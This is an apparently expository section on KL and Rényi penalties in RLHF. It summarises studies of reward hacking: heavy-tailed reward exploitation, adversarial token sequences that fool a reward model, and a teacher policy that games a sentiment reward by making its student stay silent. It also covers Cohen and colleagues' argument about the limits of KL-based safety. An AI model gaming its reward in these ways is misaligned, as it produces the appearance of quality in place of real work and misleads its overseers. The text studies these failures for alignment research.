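The Rényi divergence D_α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log C^π when α = 2. For α above 1, a limit on D_α provably limits the gain in measured reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. However, limiting this gain does not guarantee any improvement in true quality.

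They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and made its scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. All runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty.

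Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scores too highly. This produced heavy-tailed scores without altering the reward, and the penalties differed in the same way as before. The setup was still artificial because the reward model was not given the prompt.

Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic and drop the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty greatly helped policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on a pessimistic one did better without it.

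### A reference policy that imitates trusted people

A KL penalty is sometimes used as a safety measure, to keep a policy from doing things that the people imitated by the reference policy would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the reference policy does not ensure this, because the reference policy only approximates those people.

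A policy can have a small KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted people and still have a large divergence from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The model is still a good imitation, since KL(people‖model) is only 0.01 nats. A trained policy that exactly matches the model has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes that action.

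The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how people act. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered so that people behave as before until some new event happens, and then act to maximize the reward. Since the event has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the data as well as the original, and the imitator cannot rule it out.

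If the clause takes 30 extra bits, the altered hypotheses keep at least about a billionth of the total weight. Once the event happens, a reward-maximizing policy diverges from the imitator by at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, however long it continues. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly, so the safe KL limit grows slowly too.

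One experiment tested for a similar effect in practice, with the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and the student in a chat. A policy was trained to play the teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies and a strict KL limit for the whole 256-token episode. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and the policy learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back.

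With a limit of 20 nats, the policy used most of its divergence on the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, it could only partly keep up the silence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. In longer episodes, the divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token.

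This experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that a policy can switch to a simple behavior that people would rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy, but the behavior was silence, which is far from catastrophic. The idealized imitator also cannot be computed, and real language models may generalize differently.

The proposed alternative applies pessimism to the reference policy. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.001 to an action, the imitator uses 0.001. The resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

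If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. Limiting a policy's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the people, which is never larger. Requests for help become rarer over time. But the method again depends on realizability, and nobody yet knows how to approximate the method well for a large model. Cohen and colleagues add that staying close to human behavior could limit what a system more capable than people can achieve.

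The problem they describe arises from training an imitator to maximize a reward. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the same researchers, examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would itself pose an extinction risk, and argues that all six fail.

### What raters prefer and what is true

Even if every premise held and training were perfect, the resulting policy would be optimal only for what raters prefer. Raters may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, or pleasing advice to helpful advice. In those cases, more data would only make the estimate of the wrong objective more precise.

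Suppose the reference policy answers a question wrongly 30% of the time, and correct and wrong answers differ in no other way. The table shows how the error rate of the best penalized policy depends on how often raters pick the correct answer over the wrong one.

| Raters pick the correct answer | Error rate at β = 1 | Error rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 22% | 0.7% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 30% |
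| 40% of the time | 39% | 96% |

The error rate stays at 30% for every β when raters cannot tell the answers apart. If raters slightly prefer one answer, a policy trained with a small β will almost always give that answer. A larger β limits the damage from misled raters, but it preserves more of the reference policy's errors when raters are right.

Shirali and colleagues say that a policy trained on the average reward across all raters is a tool for making decisions and should not stand in for people's collective interests, even when the estimate of that average is accurate. They also regard the choice of whose preferences to count, and how much weight to give them, as a social and political question, because a policymaker may have good reason to give disadvantaged people more weight.
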